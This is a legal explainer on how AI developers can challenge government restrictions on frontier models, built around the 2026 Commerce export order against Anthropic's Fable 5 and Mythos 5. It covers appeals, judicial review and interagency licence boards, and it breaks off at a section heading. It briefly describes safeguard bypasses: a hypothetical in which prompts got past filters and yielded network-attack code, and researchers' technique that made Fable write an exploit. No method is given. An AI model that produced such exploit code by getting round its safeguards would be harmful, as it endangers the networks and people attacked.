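# How AI developers can contest government restrictions on frontier models

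## Kinds of restriction and kinds of review

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Governments have begun to restrict these models by stopping or limiting their release, sale, export or use. Which body can hear a developer's objection depends largely on the restriction's legal form. Four events in 2026 made this a practical matter. In March the US Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) excluded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from its supply chain. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it lifted the order on 30 June, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. At about the same time, the Trump administration asked OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to release its model GPT-5.6 in stages, according to press reports.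 On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against general-purpose models, including by ordering a model off the market if necessary.

### Five forms of restriction

The June order was a licence requirement under export law. The Commerce Department did not publish it, but a US official confirmed that the department had sent it, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Under that Act, the department can privately tell one company that it needs a licence for exports that would otherwise not need one. The department has sent these notices, known as is-informed letters, fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China.

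The department can also impose a licence requirement by public rule. It did so on 16 November 2026 for advanced chips bound for overseas data centres with Chinese customers. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports a 60-day comment period, though the rule was due to take effect before it ended.

In theory, a licence requirement stops exports without affecting sales to Americans. That distinction is hard to apply to a model that people use over the internet. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

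Exclusion from government procurement is narrower, because the developer can still sell to the public. The Secretary of War can keep a supplier out of the department's contracts, including the work that contractors and subcontractors do under them, if he finds that the supplier poses a supply-chain risk. Two statutes give him this power. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers the risk that "any person" will. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out this difference. The Secretary used both statutes against Anthropic, which had to fight in two courts and won in only one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the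 government needed to win only one of the cases.

A developer is legally free to refuse a request to delay or stage a release, but such requests work because the people making them hold other powers. The government maintains that nothing here is compulsory. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, and a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases. The same CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two unnamed people who said that the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models. Outsiders could not check either account against the rules, because the administration had still not published its framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions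 About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

In the EU, the Commission can restrict models through its AI Office. It can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model. The office sent its first formal demands on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such an order removes the model only from the EU market.

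The last kind of restriction is a penalty sought in court under an AI statute, which does not by itself stop a developer from doing anything. Under American state laws of this type, a state attorney general who thinks that a developer has broken the statute must sue and prove the case, and a judge hears evidence from both sides before the developer owes anything. The European Commission, by contrast, can itself fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and the provider then has to go to court to have the fine overturned.

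### One refusal, three reviewers

Suppose an agency bars the release of a new model. The agency's testers have reported that phrasing requests in a particular way got past the model's safeguards in 18 of 60 attempts and produced working code for attacks on computer networks. The agency sends a one-page letter that cites its statute and the finding but omits the method and the numbers. This hypothetical is close to Anthropic's description of the June order.

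In an administrative appeal, the developer asks the executive branch to change the decision, either at a higher level of the agency or through a separate body. In judicial review, it asks a court to examine whether the decision was lawful. Reviews also differ in how much the reviewer may reconsider. In merits review, the reviewer may decide the question afresh and substitute its own answer. In legality review, the reviewer considers only whether the agency had the power to act, followed the procedure and reasoned rationally from the evidence. An administrative appeal can be of either kind, depending on the rules that create it. American courts that review agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on the subject, almost always limit themselves to legality.

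A merits reviewer would ask whether this model should stay off the market. She might think 18 successes in 60 tolerable if the developer watches for misuse and closes offending accounts within minutes, or intolerable if the code could bring down a hospital's network. She could call for new tests, consider a repair the developer made after the letter arrived, and allow release only to vetted customers.

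A judge on legality review has less discretion, and may have to uphold a ban even if they think the model is safe enough. The judge decides whether the statute covers AI models, whether the agency met any duty to warn the developer or consider a milder measure, and whether a reasonable official could have reached the same conclusion from the evidence on file. For the last question, American courts use the arbitrary-and-capricious test, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied to one of the Pentagon's designations in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An agency fails the test if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise.

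In an independent technical review, experts who answer to neither the developer nor the agency re-examine the technical claim. They would check whether the method for bypassing the safeguards works when someone else tries it, how much skill and time it takes, and whether the testers used the safeguards that customers will get or an earlier version. They would also check whether the resulting code runs and whether the same person could get it from a model already on sale. They would not interpret the statute or decide how much risk is acceptable.

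That last question can decide a case. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied to the June order that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without any bypass. The order did little for safety if that was true, and the company's case was much weaker if it wasn't. Nobody can settle the point by reading the statute. Anthropic also argued that a narrow bypass should not be cause to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That argument belongs before a merits reviewer because it concerns how much risk to accept. A court limited to legality could hear it only in another form, such as a complaint that the agency never considered a less restrictive measure.

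### Record, deference and remedy

A reviewing court normally relies on the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it made its decision, rather than gathering its own evidence. In the invented case, the record would include the testers' report, the letter and anything the developer had submitted beforehand. A study the developer commissioned the following month would come too late to be included. The rule can also hurt the agency. In the Pentagon case, the California court found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. Courts also make exceptions. The judge admitted an email from outside the record because it was relevant to whether the stated reasons were a pretext.

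Deference is the weight a reviewer gives to the original decision-maker's judgement because of their expertise or constitutional role. The case for it is serious because officials see intelligence that judges do not, and they answer for the consequences if a dangerous model gets out. A judge who must choose between two teams of testers may also choose wrongly. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that backs the government's position, that the California court had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the vendor of a mission-critical military system reserves control over its lawful uses. He accepted that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review.

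The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which heard the FASCSA case, was more deferential. It required only that the Secretary's determination be reasonable, and held that courts should resolve ambiguity in the statute in the government's favour, as the law firm Steptoe explained in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). A court this deferential would probably uphold the hypothetical refusal as long as the testers' report existed and was not absurd. A more demanding judge would want to know why 18 in 60 justified a ban rather than a repair.

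A developer that wins its case may still not get its model released, depending on the remedy. A court can annul the decision ("vacate" it, in American usage), which lifts the restriction. It can remand the decision, sending it back to the agency to be made again. A reviewer with power over the merits can substitute its own decision and allow the model's release, perhaps on conditions. Annulment and remand often go together, but an American court can also remand without vacating, which leaves the restriction in force while the agency corrects its reasoning. Whether a court vacates depends on how serious the errors were and how much disruption lifting the restriction would cause. The California court held that annulment was right for the Pentagon's designation because the errors concerned the substance of the statute. It distinguished earlier D.C. Circuit cases in which the agencies had made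 only procedural mistakes and their designations had stood.

A court may also find a procedural error harmless and order no remedy, as the D.C. Circuit did with the Pentagon's failure to follow FASCSA's procedure before the exclusion. Even if a court annuls a restriction, the agency can reimpose it. In the invented case, the agency could attach the test report, write three pages of reasons and lawfully bar the model again within the week.

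### Evidence that the parties cannot freely share

The main difficulty is that the evidence needed to test a refusal may be classified, commercially secret or dangerous to publish. To check the refusal in the invented example, a reviewer would need the bypass, the transcripts of the 60 attempts and access to the model. If the bypass appeared in a public court file, anyone who found it could use it until the developer repaired the safeguard. The repair might be only partial, since Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to bypasses. The design of the safeguards is also a trade secret, and the agency may have learned of the bypass from an intelligence source that it would expose by explaining how it knows.

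These reasons for secrecy justify withholding information from different people. The danger of publication is a reason to keep the method from the public, but hardly from the developer, who needs it to fix the model. Trade secrecy protects the developer from its rivals. Only classification is a reason to shut the developer out, and it harms the review most, because the developer knows the model best and is the most likely to spot a mistake in the test. Anthropic said in June that the letter contained no specific details, that the government had given its evidence only verbally, and that the company had examined a report it believed to be the basis of the order, so it was partly guessing at the case against it. Outsiders knew even less. Neither the order nor the reasons were public, so they could not tell whether the government had stronger evidence than Anthropic supposed.

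### Five questions for every route

A developer choosing between routes, or a legislator designing one, needs the answers to five questions.

1. Who decides? It may be the official who imposed the restriction, a superior, a board of several agencies or a judge. Closeness to the matter brings knowledge and also a stake in the outcome. The Under Secretary who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment was negotiating a contract with Anthropic at the time.
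2. How deeply may the decider look? The answer has two parts, the choice between merits and legality and the strength of the deference.
3. How fast is it? The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply in June and lifted the order after 18 days. Anthropic's petition to the D.C. Circuit took 200 days from filing to judgment, on an expedited schedule, going by the dates in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At that pace a ruling on the June order would have come at the end of December. The FASCSA case was not over even then: the request for a rehearing by the full court was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*
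4. What evidence does the decider use, and who else sees it? In the invented case everything depends on whether the developer's engineers, or at least someone on their side, may see the bypass.
5. What remedy can the decider give? A ruling that the agency reasoned badly is worth much less to a developer if the model stays barred while the agency reasons again.

The main routes, by restriction, are these:

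| Restriction | Main route for contesting it |
|---|---|
| Licence requirement under US export law | Appeal within the Commerce Department; a court only on narrow grounds, because Congress has limited review |
| Exclusion from Pentagon supply under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Suit in a federal district court under the APA and the Constitution |
| Exclusion from Pentagon supply under FASCSA | Petition for review in the D.C. Circuit |
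| Request to delay or stage a release | No formal appeal; negotiation, or a suit in which the developer must first show that the request amounted to an order |
| Commission order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Action for annulment in the EU's General Court |
| Penalty sought in court under an American state AI statute | Defence in that court, then an ordinary appeal |

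## Appeal to the agency that issued the order

A company that receives an individual export-control order can usually appeal to the Commerce Department official who runs export controls. Anthropic had until 27 July 2026 to appeal the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but negotiations with the department ended the order on 30 June.

### The order of 12 June and how it ended

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable and Mythos, which share one underlying model. Fable went on general sale with filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work, while Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The government acted after it learned of Amazon's report, according to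 Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that, until further notice, the company needed an "individually-validated license" to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times.

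In export law, a foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered an engineer at Anthropic on a work visa as well as a customer in Paris. A company can guess from an internet address that a user is in the United States, but not whether the user is a foreign person. Anthropic therefore shut out everyone, since it had to comply at once.

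The two sides disagree about how much warning came before the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the order as a reluctant last resort against a company that put its consumer product ahead of safety. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, presents this account alongside Anthropic's position that the bypass was minor. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had an informal chance to answer before the order.

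Lutnick gave a reason in the letter but not the facts behind it. He cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Officials also worried that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

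Anthropic replied publicly the same evening. It compared Fable with other models and pointed out that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, along with Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations. The tests took thousands of hours in total, and nobody found a bypass that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order had not come through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

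Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June without result, and talks then continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, addressed to Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos to the more than 100 US institutions on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable as they were, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos came back first although it has fewer safeguards than Fable; the department could vet a hundred institutions but not the general public.

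In a third letter, on 30 June, Lutnick told Brown that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

Published accounts disagree about some of these dates. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* puts the first letter on 13 June, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) counts one week between the first letter and the second. The letters are dated 12, 26 and 30 June, so the partial exemption took two weeks. Access resumed slightly after permission was granted. Anthropic had restored Mythos to a set of US organisations by 30 June, and Fable's users regained access on 1 July.

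### The two legal bases

Lutnick relied on one statute and one regulation. The statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817 (quoted here from the official text on govinfo), concerns emerging and foundational technologies. The President first runs a process in which several agencies identify technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". That process must include public notice and comment. The Commerce Secretary then sets controls on those technologies. Under § 4817(b)(1), he may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

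Those words describe an is-informed letter well. But the power covers technology "identified" in the first stage, and it is not clear that the agencies had ever identified models like these. On 18 June four members of the House, from both parties, asked Lutnick whether the department had gone through the process and, if not, on what basis it claimed to bypass it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Commerce could answer that interim controls exist because identification is slow, and that a control that has to wait for public comment is little use against a model already on sale. That is a sensible reason for Congress to grant such a power, but it is less convincing as a reading of a provision that seems to put identification first.

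The regulation, 15 CFR § 744.22(b), is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence for "any item subject to the EAR" because of an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach a military-intelligence end use in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or two further groups of countries. The neighbouring paragraph, which PocketLaw reproduces, bars unlicensed exports only when the exporter knows that the item is going to such a use. BIS can send a letter on the basis of risk alone, so it can act on much thinner evidence.

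Mayer Brown accepts that the risk had some factual basis, given what was publicly known of the models' offensive capabilities. But the firm calls it unprecedented to use this ground for a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. The government's best answer is probably to point to the word "diversion", which also appears in the regulation. An intelligence service can hide behind a front company in a friendly country, and a rule limited to customers in China would miss it. This risk explains a restriction on customers in Singapore better than one on Anthropic's own Canadian staff.

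### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Both legal bases require an export, which raises the question of whether Anthropic exports Fable when someone in another country uses it. When a user in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model produces the answer on a server and only the answer is sent back. The model's weights, the billions of numbers needed to run a copy of it, stay on the server.

BIS had long treated similar cases as outside its rules. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote about the June order. The issue is slightly different for a foreign user inside the United States, because "releasing" technology or source code to a foreign person there counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.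 But BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who types a question into Fable sees neither its weights nor its source code.

In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks this power. The bill is some evidence of that, but legislators also pass bills to settle doubts about existing law, and this one had not become law at the time of writing.

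Commerce has two serious arguments in reply. One concerns distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories did this to its models. If a rival can use enough answers to reproduce much of what a model can do, then access gives away some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. A skilled programmer can sometimes do this with a lot of work, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reconstructing source code does not count as a release, the possibility of distillation probably should not either.

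The other argument, which Rozenshtein raises, treats the models' answers as the export. This avoids the problem of release, because the answers plainly reach the user. The EAR define "technology" to include information necessary for the development or use of other controlled items, which could arguably cover instructions for a cyberattack. But most answers contain no such information, and the June letter restricted the models as a whole. To justify that, Commerce would have to say that it could not trust Anthropic's filters to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and that claim again depends on how serious the jailbreak was.

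Commerce's claim is strongest for foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein thinks a control on weights fits the law best, but it would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees a broader mismatch, since export law developed around things that cross borders and Anthropic sells access to a capability. On the existing texts, Anthropic had the stronger argument about ordinary use. Legion LegalTech, a customer, filed a court challenge on 23 June. Anthropic could have made the same points to BIS without going to court.

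### How an appeal works

Under Part 756 of the EAR, an appeal goes to the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Jeffrey Kessler held the post in the summer of 2026. The version of BIS's *Part 756* current on 10 August 2026 shows no amendment since December 2020, so the same rules applied to the June letter.

Anyone "directly and adversely affected by an administrative action taken by BIS" may appeal. Anthropic would qualify. A foreign employee who lost access to the models, or a customer whose product ran on Fable, probably would too, since the rule does not limit appeals to the company named in the order.

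The Under Secretary must receive the appeal within 45 days of the date on the notice. The appellant sends a full written statement that explains precisely how the action harms it and why BIS should reverse or modify it. The Under Secretary can ask for more information, but ordinarily refuses submissions that arrive more than 30 days after the appeal or after a submission he requested. An appellant can ask for a partial reversal. For example, Anthropic could have asked BIS to exempt its own staff and a list of vetted organisations, which is roughly what Lutnick granted on 26 June.

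An appellant that wants a hearing must request it in writing when it files, and the Under Secretary may refuse. Hearings are informal and courts' rules of evidence do not apply, although the Under Secretary can require sworn testimony on disputed facts. The appellant bases its presentation on material that it has already submitted or that the department has made available. It must pay for a transcript if it wants one.

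The Under Secretary may decide the case himself or delegate it to his deputy or another BIS official. He may also appoint a coordinator from anywhere in the Commerce Department to help with the appeal and run the hearing. That could be useful in an AI case because the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employs people who test frontier models. A coordinator who runs the hearing must write a report and recommend a decision, but the recommendation does not bind the Under Secretary.

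The appeal is a merits review with weak protections for the appellant. The Under Secretary can consider any relevant document available to BIS and consult anyone he likes. Part 756 does not require him to show the appellant what he has read, so Anthropic might have had to rebut a report that the department had never formally given it. He must give written reasons and decide within a "reasonable time", which could mean days or months. His decision is final within the department.

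The order remains in force during an appeal, but the appellant can ask for a stay, which the Under Secretary may grant after allowing a response. Both of Anthropic's models were switched off, so the decision on a stay might have mattered more to the company than the final decision.

### Whether the June letter was open to appeal

Part 756 does not allow appeals against the making, amendment or revocation of a regulation. It also excludes most penalties and orders that deny export privileges, decisions on removing or modifying entries on several lists of restricted foreign parties, and one type of decision about a licence exception for military goods. It does not exclude is-informed letters.

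How BIS imposes a restriction can therefore determine whether a developer can formally appeal. Section 744.22(b) lets BIS impose the same licence requirement either by writing privately to one company or by publicly amending the regulations. A company that gets a letter can appeal, but one affected by an amendment can only ask BIS to change the rule, which anyone may do at any time.

The June letter may fall outside Part 756, which covers action "taken by BIS", because Lutnick, who signed it, is the Secretary of Commerce and the bureau's superior. Commerce could argue that he acted for himself under § 4817, which gives its power to "the Secretary". Anthropic could answer that he also relied on § 744.22(b), which gives its power to BIS, and that the department would have trouble defending the letter under that regulation if it was not an action of BIS. Anthropic's reading is also supported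 by the terms of the requirement, which was to last until a later letter from BIS revised or rescinded it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kessler also described such letters as something "we issue" when he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July.

Anthropic would probably win that argument, at least for the part of the letter based on the regulation. It would then be asking Kessler to overrule his boss, Lutnick. Part 756 does not prevent Kessler from doing so, but Lutnick could presumably sign another letter the next day. Delegating the appeal would not help, because Kessler can delegate it only to his subordinates.

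### Licence, reconsideration or negotiation

Anthropic had other ways to approach the department, and the one Lutnick set out in the letter was to apply for a licence. An applicant accepts the requirement, at least for the moment, and asks permission for particular exports. The departments of State, Defense and Energy help review licence applications, but they do not have to review is-informed letters. A licence might have suited Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company may have needed to fix the weakness that worried the government. It was a poor fit for Fable because it had a huge number of users and they kept changing.

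The company could also ask Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to reconsider. The request has no required form or deadline, and he does not have to give a reasoned answer. If the company offers something in return, the request becomes a negotiation.

Negotiation ended the restriction. The letters of 26 and 30 June removed the licence requirement, first in part and then completely. They did not grant a licence or decide an appeal, and Anthropic's chronology mentions neither a licence application nor an appeal. US officials had told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns, according to Bloomberg's sources in a report that Fortune (2026) carried on 27 June. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Other pressure may have helped, since more than 80 cybersecurity executives had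 signed an open letter against the order and Congress was asking questions. But Lutnick credited Anthropic's cooperation in his letters.

The company made concessions to get this result. The new filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. According to DW's report on the third letter, Anthropic also agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce may bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the letter, notes that the specific terms of those commitments remain secret. A developer that won an appeal outright would not owe the department such commitments, although an Under Secretary with power to modify an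 order might well attach conditions too.

A company can file an appeal and continue negotiating. Doing both may be prudent, since a developer that is still in talks on the 45th day and has not filed risks losing the right to appeal.

### Speed, expertise and self-judgement

An internal appeal is more promising than it might seem from the June episode. The Under Secretary's staff can read classified evidence without a judge arranging access, and the bypass and the design of the safeguards can stay out of public files. The Under Secretary can also decide the merits. A court confined to the administrative record would normally ignore Anthropic's new filter because it did not exist on 12 June, but he could test it and allow the model back based on the results. He could also rule that access is not an export, or decide that the risk was real but a narrower order would address it.

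Another potential advantage is speed. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass defended the department's handling of the case partly on this ground, and the department did reach a partial solution in two weeks. But that was a negotiation in which both sides wanted a quick result. An unwilling Under Secretary could delay an appeal for much longer.

The objection to this appeal is that the agency judges itself. Part 756 calls the procedure "reconsideration", and in this case the reviewer had a clear stake in the answer. At the July hearing, reported by S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that the letter had rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.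 An independent reviewer would have wanted to ask CAISI what it had told BIS before 12 June.

According to S&P Global, Kessler also told the committee that developers who stay out of the President's voluntary review now know that BIS can restrict their models. An official who values the order as a warning to other developers has a reason to uphold it even if he comes to doubt the evidence against the developer that received it. Kessler testified after the dispute had ended, so his testimony does not prove that he would have refused an appeal in June, but it does show why a developer might expect him to.

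A reasonable answer to the objection is that someone has to take responsibility for the risk, and an Under Secretary who allows the release of a dangerous model can lose his job in a way that an outside reviewer cannot. The department also showed that it could change its mind, but it did so in private, after extracting commitments, and left no reasoned decision that the next developer could rely on. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* criticises the original order on similar grounds, as the work of a few people acting in private on reports that nobody else could read.

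Spencer Fane complains that the June 30 letter does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal if Commerce reimposes the controls on Anthropic. Part 756 would still apply regardless of the letter. A new is-informed letter would start a new 45-day period to appeal, but if Lutnick signed that letter too, Anthropic would face the same argument about whether BIS had acted at all.

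## Review by boards of several agencies

In an appeal under Part 756, the Commerce Department judges its own order. One way to correct for that is a multi-agency board, on which officials from several departments advise or decide together. Such a board may consult its members before an agency acts, so that the Pentagon, for example, can comment on an export before Commerce allows it. It may also settle disputes between departments or hear appeals from companies hurt by a decision. In export control, the boards mostly consult and settle disputes. A developer can sometimes put its case to them but can almost never make them reconsider a decision.

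### The licence ladder

These boards review licence applications. An is-informed letter only imposes a licence requirement, so a developer who receives one reaches the boards by applying for a licence. President Clinton set up the procedure in December 1995 with Executive Order 12981, printed in the Federal Register's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). Section 750.4 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750* implements it.

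Commerce has nine days after registering an application to check it and refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite both a statute and a regulation. If a department misses the deadline, Commerce may treat it as having no objection.

When the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee. Its chair is a civil servant at Commerce, and representatives of the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA attend without a vote. The committee usually doesn't vote, and the chair decides alone within 14 days after hearing the recommendations.

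A department that disagrees with the result has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials at assistant-secretary level decide by majority vote within 11 days. Commerce chairs this committee too. A department can appeal that decision within five days to the Export Administration Review Board, where the secretaries of the four departments have 11 days to decide by majority vote. The Commerce Secretary chairs the board, so a dispute over a licence for Fable would have come before Howard Lutnick, who signed the June letter. A department that loses there has five days to appeal to the President.

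The chair of the Operating Committee might not have decided a Fable application alone. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 to 2021, explains in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce’s Operating Committee* that it votes on a few kinds of case, which since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 have included cases involving emerging and foundational technologies. If Lutnick was right to rely on the emerging-technology provision in June, the other three departments could have outvoted Commerce at the first step.

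### A contested application

Suppose a developer wants a licence for 40 foreign engineers to work on a model that an is-informed letter covers. Commerce, State and Energy are willing to approve it. The Pentagon objects because it thinks a foreign intelligence service could recruit one of the engineers. The chair decides alone, and everyone takes the full time allowed.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce registers the application |
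| 9 | Commerce refers it to the other three departments |
| 39 | State and Energy recommend approval, the Pentagon denial |
| 53 | The Operating Committee's chair approves the licence |
| 58 | The Pentagon appeals, in a letter from a Senate-confirmed official |
| 69 | The Advisory Committee votes 3–1 for the licence |
| 74 | The head of the Pentagon appeals in writing to the Review Board |
| 85 | The Review Board votes 3–1 for the licence |
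| 90 | The head of the Pentagon appeals to the President |

Although the Pentagon has lost three times, it has held up the licence for 37 days after the chair approved it. The wait could be longer, because the President has no deadline. The case can also take more than 90 days to reach the President, because the clock stops while the applicant answers certain questions, while officials check the recipient or seek assurances from a foreign government, and during any delay the applicant agrees to. The chair's 14 days may not be a firm limit either, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* describes them as an average. Commerce lifted the June order after 18 days, when this application would still have been with the reviewing departments.

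Suppose the chair refuses the licence on day 53. State can appeal, but the developer can't. If State doesn't appeal within five days, perhaps because it would rather save its influence for another case, the chair's decision is final. The developer can lobby State to appeal, but State has no duty to do so.

Within five days of the decision, Commerce sends the developer a notice that it intends to deny the licence. The notice must state the legal basis and any changes that might get the application approved. It must also give the specific considerations behind the decision, as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The developer has 20 days to respond. Unless Commerce tells the developer within 45 days of the notice that it has changed its decision, the denial becomes final, and the developer then has another 45 days to appeal. In the example, the notice arrives on day 58, the denial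 becomes final on day 103 and the time for an appeal runs out on day 148. The appeal goes to the Under Secretary under Part 756, so a single official at Commerce decides it.

Before the chair decides, the developer may present information in person at an open session of the Operating Committee, but it won't hear what the departments tell one another. Kim writes that companies learn the decision but not the details of each agency's concerns or of any information the agencies added during their discussions. A developer could therefore spend its time at the open session rebutting the wrong objection. The executive order also denies outsiders any enforceable right to administrative or judicial review.

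The escalation process does, though, give a department a real review on the merits. Officials can read classified evidence and weigh the economic cost of a denial against the security risk. They can approve a licence with conditions, but the licence requirement stays in place. A developer that thinks Commerce had no power to require a licence cannot get a ruling on that argument from the boards.

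Few applications are escalated. Kim estimated in 2021 that about 1% reached the Operating Committee and 5% to 10% of those went on to the Advisory Committee, or 5 to 10 of every 10,000 applications. The Review Board rarely saw one. Applications involving frontier models would probably be escalated more often, because novel questions are one of the usual reasons for a dispute.

### Leaving the Entity List

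The Entity List names companies and other parties, mostly foreign, to which exporters may not supply specified goods or technology without a licence. An American developer would not normally be on it, but a foreign AI laboratory might be. A listed company can put its own case before a board, a right Commerce added to the regulations in a rule published in the Federal Register (2008).

The board is the End-User Review Committee, chaired by Commerce, with members from State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a majority can add a company to the list, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list even if all the others want it removed.

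The company sends a written request with supporting information, and the chair passes it to every member. The members vote within 30 days unless they all agree to delay the vote. The company then gets a reply stating the decision, which it cannot appeal under Part 756. It therefore has less recourse inside the department than an American developer that has received an is-informed letter.

A department that favours removal can try to overturn another department's veto by appealing to the Advisory Committee and then to the Review Board, where a majority is enough at both stages. Only a department can appeal, so a listed company that has persuaded three of the four departments still needs one of them to appeal.

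The same committee decides which foreign buyers become "validated end-users", who may receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to grant that status but only a majority to withdraw it. In both procedures, loosening a control takes more votes than tightening one.

### The classification appeals panel

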